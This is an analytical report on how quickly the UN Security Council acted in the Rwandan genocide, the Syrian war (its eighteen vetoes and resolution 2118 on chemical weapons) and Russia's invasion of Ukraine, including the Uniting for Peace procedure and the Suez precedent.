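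Kuperman replied that Des Forges's own 1999 book said "hundreds of thousands" had been killed within two weeks. He wrote that only one of the three scenarios in the CIA study predicted killing on that scale. A newspaper article Des Forges published on 17 April 1994 did not raise the possibility of genocide. Kuperman added that Hutu forces in Kigali outnumbered the evacuation troops by five to one, and that the massacres had continued for three months despite foreign condemnation.

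Kuperman seems to be right about the speed, but his date for when governments could have known is too late. He wrote that the RPF rebels did not use the word genocide until 17 April, but the Carlsson inquiry found that they had used it in a letter to the Council on 13 April. He also believed that Dallaire did not know of massacres outside Kigali, but The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, reports that by 12 April Dallaire had learned of heightened atrocities in Gisenyi, in the north-west. Dallaire's day 2 report of an organized campaign of terror would have been reason enough to send troops, even without proof of a nationwide genocide.

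The case for sending soldiers from the United States is weak even with the earlier date. If Clinton had given the order on 8 April, twelve days sooner, they would still not have stopped the rural massacres until between 3 and 13 May, according to Kuperman's timetable. Des Forges's argument therefore depends on the troops who were already nearby.

### How fast the killing went

The best numerical evidence comes from Kibuye, a prefecture in western Rwanda. Ibuka, a survivors' organization, sent about 200 people house to house there and recorded the names of 59,050 victims. *Death and survival during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda* (Verwimp, 2004) estimates from this register that 75 per cent of Kibuye's Tutsi were dead before the end of April. The killing came in bursts. In Mabanza, one of Kibuye's nine communes, almost half of the victims with a known date of death died on 13 April or 17 April,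 when attackers overran a hill, a church and a football stadium.

The main exception was Bisesero, a mountainous area where Tutsi fought back for more than a month. Almost a quarter of the Tutsi who died in Kibuye had joined that resistance, which would be about 14,000 people. A force arriving there in early May would have found many of them still alive.

The register's enumerators recorded a date of death for only 25,716 of the victims, and almost no dates in one commune (Verwimp, 2001, *A Quantitative Analysis of Genocide in Kibuye Prefecture, Rwanda*). In Mabanza they had dates for about 50 per cent of people who died in the big massacres but only 30 per cent of those who died in houses, woods or hills. The raw figures may therefore make the killing look faster than it was, though Verwimp adjusted his later estimate for differences between communes. The killing may also have been faster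 in Kibuye than in the rest of Rwanda, because Kibuye's Tutsi had nowhere to flee.

Large-scale killing began later in other prefectures. In Butare, in the south, a Tutsi prefect kept the prefecture fairly calm until the government removed him on 18 April, day 12. In Gitarama, in the centre, large-scale killing began around day 15. Kuperman estimated that about half of the victims nationwide had been killed by day 15, and about 350,000, or 70 per cent, by late April. The remaining 30 per cent died over the next two and a half months.

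### What an earlier vote could have bought

This calculation assumes that half of the 500,000 victims were dead by day 15, 70 per cent by day 24 and all of them by day 103, with a steady rate of killing between those days. On that basis, 40 per cent were dead by day 12, which matches Kuperman's estimate. The calculation also assumes that a government orders its troops to deploy on the day the Council votes.

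How soon troops can act depends on who sends them. Kuperman thought that a light brigade could begin major operations about ten days after an order, and that 6,000 troops could stop large-scale killing in the south and west in about 21 days. The UN was much slower. After 69 days, UNAMIR was still at a tenth of its newly authorized strength. The table gives the share of victims already dead by the time the troops are ready.

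| Day of the vote | Ready after 10 days | Ready after 21 days | A tenth of the force after 69 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | 40% (day 12) | 68% (day 23) | 88% (day 71) |
| Day 15 | 70% (day 25) | 75% (day 36) | 93% (day 84) |
| Day 41 | 80% (day 51) | 84% (day 62) | 100% (day 110) |

With troops ready in ten days, voting on day 2 instead of day 15 would have saved up to 150,000 people. With troops ready in 21 days, the same change would have saved about 34,000. Voting on day 15 instead of day 41 would have saved about 50,000 in either case. These are upper limits, because no force could have stopped every killing on the day it was ready.

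The result also depends on how quickly people were killed in the first weeks. In his reply to Des Forges, Kuperman said only that half the victims had died before the end of the third week. If the halfway point was day 21, then 29 per cent of the victims, rather than 40 per cent, had died by day 12, and a force ready by then could have saved up to 55,000 more people.

### Votes, troops and mandates

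People who say that faster action would have prevented the genocide may mean that the Council could have voted in time, that troops could have arrived in time, or that the troops already in Rwanda needed only a new mandate.

The Council's rules allowed a vote in time. The Council and the government sending troops would have had to decide by day 5 for a light brigade to be operating by day 15, the end of Feil's window. According to Kuperman, Dallaire asked for 5,000 more troops on day 4, so members would have had to vote almost at once. But even on day 27 no delegation supported enforcement, and meeting sooner would not have changed that. An early resolution would also have saved few people unless a state was ready to carry it out.

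Troops could have arrived in time, because the evacuation troops did and another 1,100 soldiers were less than two hours away by air, but it is less clear how much they could have done. Kuperman estimated that half of the evacuation troops had to guard the airport and assembly points. The evacuation troops faced 2,000 elite government soldiers and several thousand regulars, as well as militia and police, and the RPF had threatened to attack them if they stayed. Kuperman also thought they would have struggled to reach the countryside, where about 95 per cent of Rwandans lived.

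Still, events in Butare and Gitarama lend some support to Feil and Des Forges. Both prefectures had many Tutsi and were largely resisting the genocide during the second week. If foreign troops had controlled Kigali by then, the government might not have been able to spread the massacres to these prefectures. According to Human Rights Watch, Colonel Théoneste Bagosora, a leader of the extremists, and his supporters used two weeks of foreign inaction to argue that the genocide could succeed. But the massacres in Kibuye had begun by the end of the first week, so a force in the capital would probably have come too late for most people there.

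Faster authorization could have mattered most for the troops already in Rwanda, because they could have acted on a new mandate without waiting for deployment. Feil noted that even after the Council cut the mission, about 450 peacekeepers guarded almost 25,000 people at a stadium, a hospital, hotels and other sites in Kigali. Kuperman himself wrote that the extremists generally avoided large massacres in front of foreign observers. But in Kibuye, thousands of people died at the football stadium while a German doctor was living at the hospital beside it. A lone civilian was probably much less of a deterrent than armed soldiers with permission to shoot.

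But a mandate alone would not have been enough. UNAMIR had no reserves of food, water or ammunition. Feil also reported that every government except Ghana's had ordered its contingent to protect itself at all costs, and a Council resolution would not have cancelled those orders. UNAMIR had already received slightly wider authority in early February, when UN headquarters allowed it to help recover illegal weapons. By mid-March it had captured only 16 weapons and 100 grenades, because its rules required it to work with Rwandan police, who warned the extremists. Dallaire thought that the original force, with some reinforcement and firm political backing, could have coped only with scattered local bands, and he expected more organized resistance. He was therefore less optimistic than the Carlsson inquiry, which held that 2,500 troops should have been able to stop or limit the massacres.

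Kuperman did think that one measure, reinforcing UNAMIR before the genocide began, had a good chance of averting it. He had in mind about 3,500 more high-quality troops in Kigali, with armoured vehicles, helicopters and authority to seize weapons without the Rwandan police. He believed Rwanda's cabinet would have consented because it still included the moderates who had negotiated the Arusha agreement. Belgium asked for reinforcements and a stronger mandate in January and February 1994. The United States and Britain blocked the request before it came to a vote, citing the cost and the danger to peacekeepers.

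## Why could the Council remove Syria's declared chemical weapons but not stop the war?

Russia used its veto over Syria eighteen times between October 2011 and July 2023, and China joined in ten of those vetoes. No permanent member had used its veto over Rwanda in 1994. *The UN Security Council in the 21st Century* (von Einsiedel, Malone and Stagno Ugarte, 2015) reported a widespread view that Syria was the Council's biggest failure since Rwanda.

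On 27 September 2013, 37 days after a gas attack near Damascus, all fifteen members voted for resolution 2118, which obliged Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Russia and the United States had agreed on the plan two weeks earlier, and Syria's government had accepted it. The resolution did not restrict fighting with other weapons, and its drafters did not say who had carried out the attack.

### 141 days to a first statement

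Protests against President Bashar al-Assad's government spread across Syria in mid-March 2011. This report counts 15 March as day 0 because the later UN human rights inquiry covered events from that date. The government shot at protesters, cut phones and internet in restive towns and expelled foreign journalists. Whidden's doctoral thesis, *The Politics of Peace Enforcement* (2025), argues that this blackout made Assad easier to defend at the UN. When the Council discussed Syria in April, India pointed to the lack of information about who was attacking the security forces, and Russia said the violence did not come from one side only. Russia also denied that there was any threat to international peace, and the Council usually bases Chapter VII measures on finding such a threat.

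On day 71 Britain, France, Germany and Portugal circulated a draft resolution without sanctions. By then the press was reporting at least 1,100 deaths. China and Russia called the crisis a domestic matter, and Brazil, India and South Africa joined them in arguing that the Council had no mandate to tell a government how to reform. The sponsors never put the draft to a vote.

Syrian forces killed at least 100 people in the city of Hama on day 138. Three days later, on 3 August, the Council issued a presidential statement, its first on the crisis. Members condemned the authorities' use of force against civilians and, because some of them also blamed the opposition, urged all sides to show restraint. They could not agree to say that the government might have committed crimes against humanity. The statement took three days, so drafting explains very little of the time before it.

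### The first veto

In mid-August the UN human rights chief, Navi Pillay, told the Council in a closed meeting that the repression might amount to crimes against humanity. She suggested that members might refer Syria to the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for such crimes. Britain circulated a draft with sanctions on Syrian officials, and Russia answered with one that called for dialogue.

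The European sponsors then weakened their text to win Russia over. By the time France forced a vote on 4 October, day 203, they had dropped the sanctions but kept a demand that the government stop using force and a warning that after 30 days the Council would consider its options, including non-military measures under Article 41. Nine members voted in favour, Russia and China voted against, and Brazil, India, Lebanon and South Africa abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution Condemning Syria's Crackdown*, 2011).

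Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said that members disagreed about the whole approach, not mainly the wording. He objected to the accusing tone towards Damascus and the threat of sanctions, and he warned that Assad's fall could destabilize the region. He was also alarmed that people now described NATO's air campaign in Libya as a model. In March 2011 the Council had authorized force to protect civilians there, and the campaign had then helped rebels drive Muammar Gaddafi from power. China's ambassador, Li Baodong, argued that sanctions might make things worse and that the Council should respect Syria's sovereignty.

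Britain's ambassador replied that the sponsors had named Article 41 to make clear that any further steps would be non-military. Susan Rice, for the United States, called the Libya argument a ruse by governments that would rather sell arms to Syria. But the sponsors had refused to include language ruling out military intervention. Russia objected to this, and South Africa gave it as one of its reasons for abstaining. If the sponsors thought Libya was a pretext, they could easily have shown this by accepting the language.

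Russia had other reasons to protect Assad. Its naval facility at Tartus in Syria was its only military foothold in the Mediterranean, and Syria took about eight per cent of its arms exports in 2011. Whidden gives more weight to Russia's wish to counter US influence in a region where Syria was its last ally. Two diplomats she interviewed stressed different reasons. Martin Briens, a former French ambassador to the UN, said that Syria was a much stronger interest for Russia than Libya had been. Miguel Berger, a former German deputy ambassador, said that the use of the Libya mandate had a lot to do with Russia's hardening position.

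The next vote helps separate the two explanations. In February 2012 Morocco submitted a draft supporting an Arab League plan for a political transition in Syria, and the Council voted on it three days later. This time the sponsors specified that the text did not authorize military action under Article 42. Russia and China vetoed the draft, but every other member voted in favour, including India and South Africa, which had abstained in October.

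Fear of another Libya therefore explains the October abstentions fairly well, but it can't be the whole reason for Russia's vetoes. Russia could still object that the Arab League wanted Assad to hand power to his deputy, which was another way of changing the regime, but that is an objection to losing an ally rather than to foreign bombing. China had less at stake in Syria. Diplomats whom Whidden cites attribute its votes to solidarity with Russia and attachment to the principle of state sovereignty.

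### Observers without a ceasefire

Russia and China did support one attempt to stop the fighting. In the spring of 2012 Kofi Annan, the joint envoy of the UN and the Arab League, negotiated a ceasefire that Syria's government accepted. On 14 April the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2042, which sent up to 30 unarmed observers. A week later it unanimously adopted resolution 2043, which raised the limit to 300 for 90 days.

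The observers could report violations but had no means of stopping them. As the fighting worsened, their commander suspended patrols on 16 June. On 19 July Western members proposed extending the mission and threatening Syria with sanctions unless it stopped using heavy weapons in towns within ten days. Eleven members voted for the draft, Pakistan and South Africa abstained, and Russia and China vetoed it. The next day the Council extended the mission for a final 30 days, and it closed on 19 August, about four months after it began.

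### Eighteen vetoes

The vote counts below come from *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments cast in formal Security Council* (2025) on SCProcedure, the website of Sievers and Daws's manual.

| Date | For–against–abstaining | Vetoes | What the sponsors wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2011 | 9–2–4 | China, Russia | Condemn the repression and warn of sanctions |
| 4 February 2012 | 13–2–0 | China, Russia | Support the Arab League's transition plan |
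| 19 July 2012 | 11–2–2 | China, Russia | Threaten sanctions over heavy weapons |
| 22 May 2014 | 13–2–0 | China, Russia | Refer Syria to the International Criminal Court |
| 8 October 2016 | 11–2–2 | Russia | Stop the bombing of Aleppo |
| 5 December 2016 | 11–3–1 | China, Russia | A seven-day truce in Aleppo |
| 28 February 2017 | 9–3–3 | China, Russia | Impose sanctions for chemical attacks |
| 12 April 2017 | 10–2–3 | Russia | Condemn a sarin attack and press Syria to help investigators |
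| 24 October 2017 | 11–2–2 | Russia | Renew the body that identified chemical attackers |
| 16 November 2017 | 11–2–2 | Russia | Renew the same body |
| 17 November 2017 | 12–2–1 | Russia | Renew the same body for 30 days |
| 10 April 2018 | 12–2–1 | Russia | Create a new body to identify chemical attackers |
| 19 September 2019 | 12–2–1 | China, Russia | A ceasefire in Idlib |
| 20 December 2019 | 13–2–0 | China, Russia | Renew aid deliveries across Syria's borders |
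| 7 July 2020 | 13–2–0 | China, Russia | Renew aid deliveries |
| 10 July 2020 | 13–2–0 | China, Russia | Renew aid deliveries |
| 8 July 2022 | 13–1–1 | Russia | Renew aid deliveries |
| 11 July 2023 | 13–1–1 | Russia | Renew aid deliveries |

The UN's own record, the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council* veto list, has the same eighteen dates. The library files a Russian veto on Yemen, from February 2018, under the same "Middle East" heading, so it is easy to count nineteen by mistake.

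Each of these drafts had the nine votes it needed, so only the vetoes defeated them. China never vetoed without Russia, and it abstained on the eight drafts that Russia blocked alone. Russia was also fighting in the war when it cast its later vetoes. Its aircraft began bombing Assad's opponents in September 2015, and a year later Russia vetoed a draft to stop the bombing of Aleppo.

The UN human rights office later estimated that the war killed more than 306,000 civilians in its first ten years. Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

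### From Ghouta to resolution 2118

On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area on the edge of Damascus. The United States counted more than 1,400 dead and blamed the Syrian government, which denied responsibility, according to The Journal, an Irish news site.

At first the Council remained deadlocked. A week after the attack, Britain showed the other permanent members a draft authorizing force. Russia opposed it, and nobody put it to a vote. The United States prepared to strike Syria without the Council's authorization. Britain's parliament voted against taking part, and President Obama then asked Congress for approval, which he was not sure to get.

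On 9 September a reporter in London asked John Kerry, the US secretary of state, whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry said Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons but wasn't about to. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, publicly proposed the handover within hours, and Syria welcomed the idea. Kerry and Lavrov worked out the details in Geneva and announced a framework on 14 September. That day Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans these weapons.

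Kerry and Lavrov later gave different explanations for Syria's agreement to give up its chemical weapons. Kerry told the Council that Obama had kept open the option of using force, and that two weeks earlier Syria would not even admit to its stockpile. Lavrov spoke of Damascus's readiness to cooperate. The timing supports Kerry's account, since Syria had stayed out of the Convention for twenty years and joined it 24 days after the attack, with US warships within range. But the threat of force had weakened by September, and Russia may also have seen the deal as a good one for Assad, who would lose his chemical weapons but keep the aircraft, artillery and tanks he was using to fight most of the war.

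The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Convention from The Hague, had to turn the framework into a timetable, and its executive council did so on 27 September. The Security Council met in New York at 8.15 that evening. The record of the UN Security Council's *7038th meeting* (2013) shows that all fifteen members sponsored the draft and voted for it before anyone made a speech. The deadlines are in an annex to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2118* (2013).

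| Date | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 21 August 2013 | 0 | Sarin attack on Ghouta |
| 14 September | 24 | US-Russian framework; Syria joins the Convention |
| 16 September | 26 | UN investigators report that someone used chemical weapons |
| 27 September | 37 | OPCW timetable and resolution 2118 |
| 1 October | 41 | Latest date for inspections to begin |
| 27 October | 67 | Latest date for Syria's formal declaration |
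| 1 November | 72 | Latest date for destroying production and filling equipment |
| 30 June 2014 | 313 | Latest date for eliminating all chemical weapons material |

The bargain took 24 days, and the Council's part took another 13. The Council authorized an advance UN team in the resolution itself, and inspectors were in Damascus four days after the vote, on the day of the first deadline. The OPCW could send inspectors quickly because it already employed them.

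Syria finished disabling its production and filling equipment on 31 October, a day early. Moving the chemicals took much longer because trucks had to carry them through a war zone to the port of Latakia. Syria missed two interim deadlines that the OPCW had set for the winter. The last containers left on 23 June 2014, 269 days after the vote, bringing the total to about 1,300 tonnes. That met the mid-2014 deadline for removing the declared chemicals from the country, but not for destroying them. A US ship finished neutralizing some 600 tonnes at sea in August, and plants in several countries destroyed the rest.

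The inspectors could remove only what Syria admitted to having or what they could find. OPCW staff spent the following years asking about gaps in Syria's declaration. The Convention also does not require states to declare chlorine stocks, because chlorine has so many ordinary uses, although using it as a weapon is illegal.

Resolution 2118 did very little about the war. On the night of the vote, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon warned that a ban on chemical weapons gave nobody permission to kill with conventional ones. The resolution endorsed a June 2012 plan for a transitional government and called for a peace conference. Kerry told the meeting that the plan meant a transfer of power, but it also required "mutual consent", so Assad's side could refuse. The conference broke up in February 2014 without a result.

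### Punishment and blame

Western governments had wanted a resolution under Chapter VII, and Russia had refused. The compromise was paragraph 21, in which the Council "decides ... to impose measures under Chapter VII" if anyone breaks the resolution or uses chemical weapons in Syria. A reader might think this made the measures automatic. The United Nations press release *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013) said that the Council "would impose" them, and Kerry told the meeting that it "will impose" them.

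Lavrov told the same meeting that the resolution did not fall under Chapter VII and allowed no automatic enforcement. He said the Council would first investigate, and any violation would have to be "100 per cent proved". The text fits his reading better because it names no measure that a state could carry out. The Journal reported that all sides agreed that further action would need a new vote. Russia could therefore veto any punishment, even though it had voted for the resolution that promised it.

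The rest of the resolution was still binding because, as von Einsiedel and colleagues point out, the Council's decisions bind members even outside Chapter VII. Syria had a legal duty to disarm, but the Council had not authorized anyone in advance to enforce it.

In the resolution, the Council also condemned the attack without saying who had fired the rockets. The UN investigators had reported on whether chemical weapons were used, not on who used them. Not assigning blame made it easier for Russia to vote in favour, but it left the Council with no way to decide whether Syria's government had broken the resolution when new attacks followed.

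On 7 August 2015, the Council unanimously created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The investigators found that Syrian government forces had used chlorine in three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and that the Islamic State group had used mustard gas in another. The first chlorine attack was in April 2014, while foreign ships were still collecting the declared stockpile.

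The attacks described in these findings were the kind of violation that paragraph 21 was written for. On 28 February 2017 Britain, France and the United States asked the Council to impose sanctions on Syrian officers and on companies linked to the attacks. The draft got nine votes, the minimum needed for adoption, but Russia and China vetoed it. Bolivia also voted against, and Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan abstained.

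Five weeks later, on 4 April, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, although Syria was supposed to have none left. Three days later, the United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base without the Council's authorization. On 12 April, Russia vetoed a draft resolution condemning the sarin attack. In late October, the Joint Investigative Mechanism blamed the Syrian government for the attack. Russia said the Mechanism's work was unreliable, partly because the investigators had not visited the town.

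The mechanism's mandate was due to expire in November. Russia vetoed a renewal on 24 October, two days before the investigators reported on Khan Shaykhun, and another on 16 November. On 17 November it vetoed a Japanese proposal to extend the mandate for 30 days while members negotiated. Twelve members voted for the proposal, and China abstained rather than vote against it. The mechanism then closed. In June 2018 the OPCW's member states, none of which has a veto there, voted to let the OPCW's own staff identify attackers in Syria.

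### Was resolution 2118 only a record of the bargain?

A sceptic could say that the Council merely repeated what Kerry and Lavrov had agreed. Lavrov came close to saying so when he told the meeting that the resolution was fully in keeping with the Geneva agreements. The OPCW set the deadlines, and Syria had already joined the Convention, handed over a first list of its weapons and invited inspectors in. The Council did not resolve the two powers' disagreement over the hardest question, which was what should happen if Syria cheated.

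The Council did add legal measures that the two powers could not have supplied by themselves. The Convention forbids its members to acquire chemical weapons or transfer them to anyone, but the plan depended on foreign ships taking Syria's stockpile away. Paragraph 10 of the resolution therefore authorized states to acquire, transport and destroy the weapons. The Council also obliged Syria to open any site to the inspectors, even if it left the Convention, and barred all other states from obtaining chemical weapons from Syria. Without the resolution, some version of the removal would probably still have gone ahead, but more slowly and on weaker legal ground.

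The Council could turn an agreement into binding duties and permissions within two weeks, but it couldn't produce the agreement. A blocked Council can move that fast only if the member that would normally veto prefers the resolution to what will happen without it. In September 2013 Russia's alternative was a US attack on its ally. The United States also had reason to prefer the resolution because, as Kerry said, strikes could only have degraded an arsenal that inspectors might remove entirely. Neither condition held in October 2011, when a Russian veto had no consequences for Assad, or in 2017, when the proposed resolutions would have punished his government or blamed it.

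Syria's consent made the 2013 vote easier, but the Council once acted without it. In July 2014 it unanimously authorized UN aid convoys to cross four border points without the government's permission. Unlike the duty to disarm, this authorization expired unless the Council renewed it, so Russia could try to block it each time. By July 2020 Russia had forced the Council to cut the crossings to one, Bab al-Hawa on the Turkish border.

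In July 2023 Brazil and Switzerland proposed extending UN aid deliveries through the Bab al-Hawa crossing for another nine months, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Two Draft Resolutions Aimed at Renewing Cross-Border Humanitarian Operations*. Russia vetoed the draft on 11 July, a day after the old mandate had expired. Security Council Report's *August 2023 Monthly Forecast* (2023) counts this as Russia's fifth veto on cross-border aid since 2019. Only Russia and China voted for Russia's own draft. Two days after the veto, Syria's government offered the UN its permission to use the crossing.

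## What happens when a permanent member is the attacker, as in Ukraine?

Russia had used its veto to protect an ally in Syria, and in Ukraine it used the veto to protect itself. It launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, and on day 1 it vetoed a draft resolution telling it to stop. On day 3 other Council members passed the matter to the General Assembly, which on day 6 demanded a Russian withdrawal by 141 votes to 5, but Russian troops stayed. The Council took three years to adopt a resolution calling for an end to the war, and did so without stating who had started it.

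### The warnings and the night of 23 February

The United States publicly warned about Ukraine in 2022, whereas UN officials had kept Dallaire's 1994 warning about Rwanda from the Council. Russia tried to block the open meeting on 31 January, 24 days before the invasion, but lost the procedural vote. Ten members voted to go ahead, Russia and China voted against, and Gabon, India and Kenya abstained, according to UN Press' *Situation along Russian Federation-Ukraine Border Can Only Be Resolved through Diplomacy*.

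Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's head of political affairs, told the meeting that Russia had reportedly sent more than 100,000 troops to the border area. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, replied that moving soldiers inside Russia was a domestic matter and that Moscow had no plans to invade. He recalled that the United States had once claimed before the Council that it had evidence of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. China's ambassador asked what basis anyone had for insisting that there might be a war. The meeting lasted about two hours and ended without a decision.

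On 17 February the United States told the Council that it expected Russia to stage a pretext, hold theatrical emergency meetings, claim that Russian speakers needed defending, launch cyberattacks and then attack. On 21 February President Vladimir Putin recognized the separatist regions of Donetsk and Luhansk in eastern Ukraine as independent states, and the Council met that night.

The Council met again at about 9.30 p.m. on 23 February, with Nebenzia in the chair because Russia held the rotating presidency. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *8974th meeting* (2022), Secretary-General António Guterres admitted that he had not believed earlier rumours of an offensive, and he appealed to Putin to stop his troops. At about 10 p.m., while ambassadors were still calling for restraint, Putin announced a "special military operation". Nebenzia told the Council that Putin had acted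 under Article 51, the Charter's self-defence clause, at the request of Donetsk and Luhansk. Before the meeting closed at 11 p.m., Albania's ambassador described reports of explosions in Kyiv.

Ukraine's ambassador, Sergiy Kyslytsya, asked Nebenzia to confirm that Russian troops were not shelling Ukraine or else give up the Council presidency. Nebenzia kept it. Rule 20 of the Council's rules of procedure lets a president decide for himself whether to step aside when the Council discusses a question that directly concerns his own country. Kyslytsya also challenged Russia's right to its seat, which it took over from the Soviet Union in December 1991 without a vote to admit it. The Charter allows the General Assembly to suspend or expel a member, but only if the Council recommends it, and Russia can veto the recommendation. Rwanda's government also had a vote on the Council in 1994, but unlike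 Russia it had no veto.

### The veto on day 1

Albania and the United States circulated a draft resolution on the morning of 24 February, according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022), and the Council voted the next day. The sponsors could take less than the usual two days because they had no hope of persuading Russia, although they negotiated for China's abstention. Reuters reported that they changed "condemns" to "deplores" and removed a reference to Chapter VII.

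Russia vetoed a draft resolution demanding that it stop its attack on Ukraine and withdraw. Eleven members voted in favour, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Several members called the veto deplorable but inevitable (UN News, *Russia blocks Security Council action on Ukraine*, 2022). Eighty-two states had co-sponsored the draft, according to the Council's newsletter (UN (2022)).

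### Why Russia could vote on its own war

The draft would have passed if Russia had abstained. Norway's ambassador said Russia should have done so in the spirit of Article 27(3), the Charter's neglected rule on when parties to a dispute must abstain. No member asked the Council to apply the rule.

A member that tried to make Russia abstain under Article 27(3) would have had to show that the draft concerned peaceful settlement, because the clause doesn't cover Chapter VII measures. Deleting the reference to Chapter VII left the draft's legal basis open, but the sponsors had still worded the text as an order to stop fighting and leave, which looks more like enforcement than mediation. Russia could also have argued that the crisis was a "situation" and not a "dispute", a distinction Council members have long applied to some crises. Or it could have denied being a party, since it had maintained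 since 2014 that the conflict in eastern Ukraine was between Kyiv and the separatists.

The Council's president would then have had to rule on the point of order, and members can overrule such a ruling by a vote. The president was Nebenzia, so he would have been ruling on his own vote. Eleven members supported the draft, so there might have been enough votes to overrule him. But the United States, Britain and France also fight wars and veto drafts about them, so enforcing Article 27(3) would restrict them too. Members have probably let the clause lapse more for this reason than because of the legal difficulties.

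Reviving the clause would have achieved less than its supporters hope. Russia could still have vetoed sanctions or the use of force, since those fall under Chapter VII. The Council could only have demanded that Russia withdraw. That demand might well have been legally binding, but nobody would have had permission to enforce it.

### Uniting for Peace, step by step

The procedure for taking a blocked crisis to the Assembly dates from the Korean War. In June 1950 the Council could recommend military help for South Korea because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. The Soviet ambassador returned in August and resumed using the veto. In November the Assembly adopted resolution 377, known as Uniting for Peace, by 52 votes to 5, with the United States as its main promoter. It works as follows:

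1. The Council fails to act on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression because its permanent members disagree.
2. Nine Council members, or a majority of all UN members (97 of 193 today), request an emergency special session of the Assembly. In 1950 the Council had eleven members and the number was seven.
3. The Assembly meets within 24 hours of the request.
4. The Assembly may recommend "collective measures" to UN members. Important recommendations on peace and security need two-thirds of the states voting for or against.
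5. Each state decides for itself whether to follow the recommendation.

Permanent members cannot veto a Council request for a special session of the General Assembly, because the request only decides where to discuss the crisis and so counts as procedural. Article 20 of the Charter lists a Council request as one way to call such a session.

The Council used the procedure on Sunday 27 February 2022, two days after Russia's veto. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2623 (2022)* is a single sentence in which the Council notes that disagreement among its permanent members has prevented it from exercising its responsibility, and calls the session. The members voted as they had on the vetoed draft, with eleven for, Russia against and three abstaining, but this time Russia's vote had no effect. The meeting took 55 minutes, according to UN Press' *Security Council Calls Emergency Special Session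 of General Assembly on Ukraine Crisis* (2022).

The Assembly opened its session the next day. On 2 March it adopted resolution ES-11/1, *Aggression against Ukraine* (UN General Assembly, 2022), by 141 votes to 5 with 35 abstentions. Only Belarus, Eritrea, North Korea and Syria joined Russia in voting against (Lederer and Peltz, Associated Press, 2022). The other twelve members did not vote.

The 24-hour rule mattered more in 1950, when the Assembly met for only a few months a year and a crisis could fall between sessions. The annual session now stays open until the next one begins, and the Assembly had already debated Ukraine on the morning of 23 February. A referral from the Council still has legal value, because Article 12 of the Charter bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute that the Council is handling, unless the Council asks for them. The Assembly has often ignored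 that limit, and the International Court of Justice accepted the practice in 2004. Even so, resolution 2623 removed any doubt that the Assembly could make recommendations on Ukraine.

States used Uniting for Peace thirteen times between 1951 and 2022, eight times through the Council and five through the Assembly, by UN Geneva's count. The closest precedent for Ukraine was the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Soviet Union vetoed a draft resolution on 7 January 1980, and two days later the Council called an emergency session of the Assembly. On 14 January the Assembly demanded, by 104 votes to 18, that foreign troops leave. The last Soviet troops left in February 1989.

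### Suez: from veto to UN troops in sixteen days

The quickest deployment under Uniting for Peace came in the Suez crisis, when the attackers included two permanent members. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October 1956 under a secret plan with Britain and France, which wanted to retake the Suez Canal after Egypt had nationalized it. The next day the United States proposed a resolution calling for Israel to withdraw and for other states not to use force. Britain and France vetoed it and a Soviet text, then began bombing Egypt.

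On 31 October the Council voted to call an emergency session of the Assembly. The motion received seven votes in favour, exactly the number required, and Britain and France voted against it. France held the Council presidency that month, as Russia would in February 2022. Neither Britain nor France could stop the referral, and members followed this precedent over Ukraine.

The Assembly demanded a ceasefire early on 2 November. Canada's foreign minister, Lester Pearson, had abstained because he thought a ceasefire needed an international force to supervise it. On 4 November the Assembly adopted his proposal to give the Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, 48 hours to plan such a force. Hammarskjöld sent a first report within a day. On 5 November the Assembly created a command for the UN Emergency Force under Canadian General E. L. M. Burns, who was already in the region leading the UN's truce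 observers. Britain and France stopped fighting late the next day, and the first UN soldiers landed in Egypt on 15 November.

| Step | Suez, 1956 | Ukraine, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack begins | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Veto | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| Council refers the matter to the Assembly | Day 2 | Day 3 |
| Emergency session opens | Day 3 | Day 4 |
| Assembly demands an end to the fighting | Day 4 | Day 6 |
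| Assembly creates a UN force | Day 7 | Never |
| First UN troops arrive | Day 17 | Never |

The two crises followed almost the same course until the Assembly made its demand. In 1956 the United States opposed its own allies and could put financial pressure on Britain. Investors were selling the pound, and Washington refused to support British borrowing from the International Monetary Fund until Britain agreed to stop fighting. A UN force then became useful to the British and French governments, because handing over to it made their retreat look less like a defeat. Governments offered more troops than Hammarskjöld needed, and Egypt consented to the force. It arrived more than a week after the fighting ended and had no orders to drive anyone out.

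Hungary shows that little of this came from the procedure itself. In the same week, on 4 November 1956, Soviet tanks attacked Budapest to crush an uprising. The same day, the Soviet Union vetoed a draft resolution, the Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly, and the Assembly told Soviet forces to withdraw. No state was ready to put pressure on Moscow, and the tanks stayed. In 2022 Russia also had nuclear weapons, and on the day the Council called the emergency session, Putin announced that he was putting them on alert.

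### Can the Assembly recommend force?

Under resolution 377, the Assembly may recommend "the use of armed force when necessary", but only after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. For a threat to the peace, it may recommend weaker measures. No state would have to follow a recommendation to use force, so UN Press overstated the Assembly's power when it wrote, in its report on resolution 2623, that the Assembly "can decide whether to use armed force".

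Lawyers disagree about whether even an Assembly recommendation would make an attack lawful. The Soviet Union argued in 1950 that the resolution broke the Charter. Nebenzia made a similar argument in 2022, telling the Council that any attempt to get around a permanent member's rights undermined the Charter. Critics point to Article 11, which requires the Assembly to refer any question that needs "action" to the Council. They add that the Charter's ban on force has exceptions for self-defence and Council authorization, but not for an Assembly vote.

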